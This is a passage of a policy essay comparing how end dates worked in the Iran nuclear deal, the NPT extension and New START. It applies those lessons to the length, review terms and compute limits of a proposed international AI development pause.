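Critics thought these dates only postponed an Iranian bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that Iran could wait for the limits to expire. A month later President Obama gave the critics some support when he told NPR, the American public radio network, that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after 13 to 15 years. In January 2018 President Trump demanded that the limits never expire, and the sunsets were one of his reasons for leaving the deal that May.

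Defenders answered that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that applied to no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also pointed out that monitoring would outlast the limits, so other governments would still see an expansion as it happened. Monitoring would have helped with detection, but it would not have lengthened the breakout time from a couple of months back to the year that Obama wanted for a response.

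The centrifuge terms gave the critics their best evidence. From January 2024, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of the two advanced models, so that it would have a stock ready to complete when the main cap lifted. The agreement itself therefore let Iran build up capacity during the pause for use afterward. The negotiators did spread the increase over several years, which was better than lifting all the limits on one day.

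The United States left the deal before the limits expired, and Iran began exceeding them in 2019, so nobody found out whether Iran would have kept to the limits and then expanded quickly. The deal therefore did not fail because its sunsets took effect, although American unhappiness about them contributed.

Governments also disagreed about whether to lift restrictions when the agreed dates arrived. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the embargo ended on schedule. In October 2023 Britain and the European Union kept missile and nuclear sanctions they had promised to lift, because Iran had far exceeded its limits.

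Britain, France and Germany would have lost snapback on 18 October 2025, the last UN sunset date, so they triggered it on 28 August. On 18 October, Iran declared that all the resolution's restrictions on its nuclear programme had ended, while the Europeans and Americans maintained that the old UN sanctions were back in force. The centrifuge cap expired three months later, after bombing had destroyed or badly damaged the plants it covered.

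The Iran deal's penalty for violations, an automatic return of UN sanctions, was due to expire before most of the limits it protected, which was a design flaw. If the deal had survived, Iran would have remained bound by the limit on its uranium stock until 2031, but breaking that limit would no longer have brought the sanctions back automatically.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

At the 25-year conference in New York in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Many other members had complained for years that those powers were not disarming, and the decision on the treaty's future gave them leverage. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the members agreed to hold stronger reviews every five years, to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996, and to work for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

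China carried out a nuclear test four days later, and France announced its final series of tests the following month. Both had just promised utmost restraint until the test ban was ready. Other members could protest, but they had already given up the threat to let the treaty lapse.

Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, so the extension wasn't a bad bargain. The promised Middle East zone had no deadline and still doesn't exist. A renewal date gives the reluctant side one strong opportunity to bargain, and that side does best to ask for things it can get by then or soon after. For the treaty itself, permanence was probably worth the loss of leverage, because repeated expiry dates would have made each member consider every few years what its neighbours might do if the treaty lapsed.

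### After New START

New START took effect in 2011 for ten years. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed one extension of five years, which they used in February 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

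The United States prepared for the end of New START. To comply with the treaty, it had converted 30 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Nautilus Institute's *After New START* notes that a law of December 2024 authorised the Air Force to convert them back once the treaty ended. The United States also had warheads in storage and, by FAS's count, could in theory add up to 400 to its land-based missiles and 800 to 900 to its submarines. That would be a very large increase, but the land-based part would need time, staff and money that the government does not have to spare.

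Events were less dramatic than this capacity suggested. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described it as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic while the two sides discussed the outlines of a future agreement, though the sides seemed far apart on what that agreement might look like.

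No negotiations took place in those six months. On 5 August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

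Neither side seems to have rushed to add warheads. In July even a critical Russian envoy said that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing their number, though it was ready to use stored warheads and reconvert aircraft (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, a report on Russia's state news site). TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* likewise describes the US Air Force as ready to act if the president orders it.

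Mutual fear may explain some of this restraint. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators in February that Russia could add warheads faster than the Americans if they started adding them. Each side already had more than enough weapons to deter the other, so neither needed to hurry. But the treaty expired less than a year ago, no inspectors are checking, and Putin's original offer covered only the year to February 2027. An end date can pass without a surge when stored capacity is slow to deploy and a small lead is worth little. At least the second condition might not hold for AI.

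### Three lengths of AI pause

Gan's model can be used to compare end dates if its assumptions are taken as an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the leader halts when its models can do machine-learning engineering without people, while computing power keeps doubling every six months and safety research continues at its usual rate. The table applies the model's equations to several end dates.

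| Months since the halt | Computing power, compared with the start | Time the leader would then need to surpass human scientists in every field | Danger at each later stage, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 months | 100% |
| 6 | 2 times | 14.4 months | 60% |
| 12 | 4 times | 11.2 months | 36% |
| 18 | 8 times | 8.6 months | 21% |
| 60 | 1,024 times | 1 month | 0.6% |

A six-month pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, would store up little potential for rapid progress afterward, but it would also gain little time. The leader would reach the last milestone 20.4 months after the halt instead of 18, a delay of only 2.4 months. The leader would make up the other 3.6 months by doing faster research on twice as many chips. Safety researchers would still get six more months, which in the model cuts the danger by two-fifths.

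A pause that the parties review every six months starts the same way, but lets them respond as computing power grows. At month 6, they might accept a doubling of chips. By month 12, computing power would be four times its original level, and they could order slower construction. The month 18 review would be critical, because in Gan's base case the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs less than a month later. Renewing it unchanged for another six months would make little sense, so the parties would have to cut those costs, limit chips or prepare to restart.

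Frequent reviews have drawbacks. The pause can end at each one, so a party can threaten to refuse renewal unless it gets concessions. Companies would also keep their training teams ready to restart at each twice-yearly review, which would reduce the time needed to break out of the pause as well as the time others need to respond.

After a fixed five-year pause, the leader would restart with a thousand times its old computing power and could pass through every remaining stage in about a month, too fast for any government to study each new model properly. Chips will probably not multiply that fast, but even if they doubled only once a year, the leader would need just five months. Better algorithms could shorten this further if research on them continued. At the recent rate of improvement, threefold a year, the compute needed for a given model would fall 243-fold in five years.

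The last column, which seems to make the long pause very attractive, deserves the most suspicion. Gan assumes that each month of safety research is as effective as the previous one at making all later models safer. But researchers who spent five years studying the same frozen models might run out of useful things to learn about much stronger ones. If so, the danger at the restart would be far greater than 0.6 per cent of its original level.

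### What the AI plans say about ending

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They list possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The draft also calls for a review conference every three years, though they accept that the interval may need to be shorter. At Gan's rate of growth, computing power would increase 64-fold between conferences.

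The parties could amend the treaty only if every member of its Executive Council agreed. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could block a restart of AI development. A country could still withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sanctions, sabotage or force against it.

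These terms remove the reward for waiting, because a country cannot leave with the chips it has accumulated. They also make the treaty much harder to join. A government would have to accept that leaving could mean losing an industry, and it might refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. Either country could use these switches if the other cheated, but it could also use them against a rival that had complied, during an unrelated crisis.

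*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that any pause would last. It adds that the race might restart in worse political conditions, and that the risk from secret projects grows the longer a pause continues. In effect, a pause without a set end date still ends, but nobody knows when. The plan therefore schedules its own halt to begin in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and to end with a supervised restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that progress should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

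The main disagreement is over whether an unsafe restart or a sudden collapse of the pause would be worse. A government that is more worried about an unsafe restart should prefer conditions to a date, because a date arrives whether or not the safety research has succeeded. One that is more worried about a sudden collapse should prefer a planned restart, because it can decide beforehand who may train what. The parties can combine the two by setting a date for a decision and keeping the limits in place until they agree on the next step, although this gives each of them a veto.

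### Slower chips or a slower restart

Governments could reduce the reward for waiting by limiting the number of chips. In Gan's equations, if the chip stock stays frozen during the pause and growth resumes afterwards, the leader still needs 18 months after the pause to reach the last milestone, however long the pause lasted. A six-month pause would then delay that milestone by a full six months instead of 2.4.

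A freeze on computing power would hurt everyone who wants to use AI. If computing power would otherwise have doubled twice in a year, users would end the year with a quarter of what they could have had. Factories would lose orders and might lose skilled workers. A freeze would also preserve the American lead in chips, which Chinese negotiators would probably resist. Limiting growth to, say, one doubling every two years would do less harm, but some of the stored-up advance would remain.

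Another approach is to let companies accumulate chips during the pause but limit how many they can use for research when it ends. For example, each company could at first use only as much computing power for research as it did before the pause, with this allowance doubling every six months. Companies would gain nothing immediately from stockpiling chips, and evaluators would have time to test each new model.

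This gets harder to enforce the longer the pause lasts. If the company used half its chips for research before the halt, research at the same computing power would need a quarter of its chips after six months, but only about one in 2,000 after five years of growth at Gan's rate. Inspectors would have to confirm that the rest were still serving customers, and a company that broke the rule could quickly switch them to research.

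A gradual restart also needs rules that stay in force after the pause ends. Under the Iran deal, monitoring of mines and centrifuge parts was to continue for years after the main limits ended. If inspections of data centres stopped on the same day as the ban on training, nobody could check that a company was keeping to its allowance.
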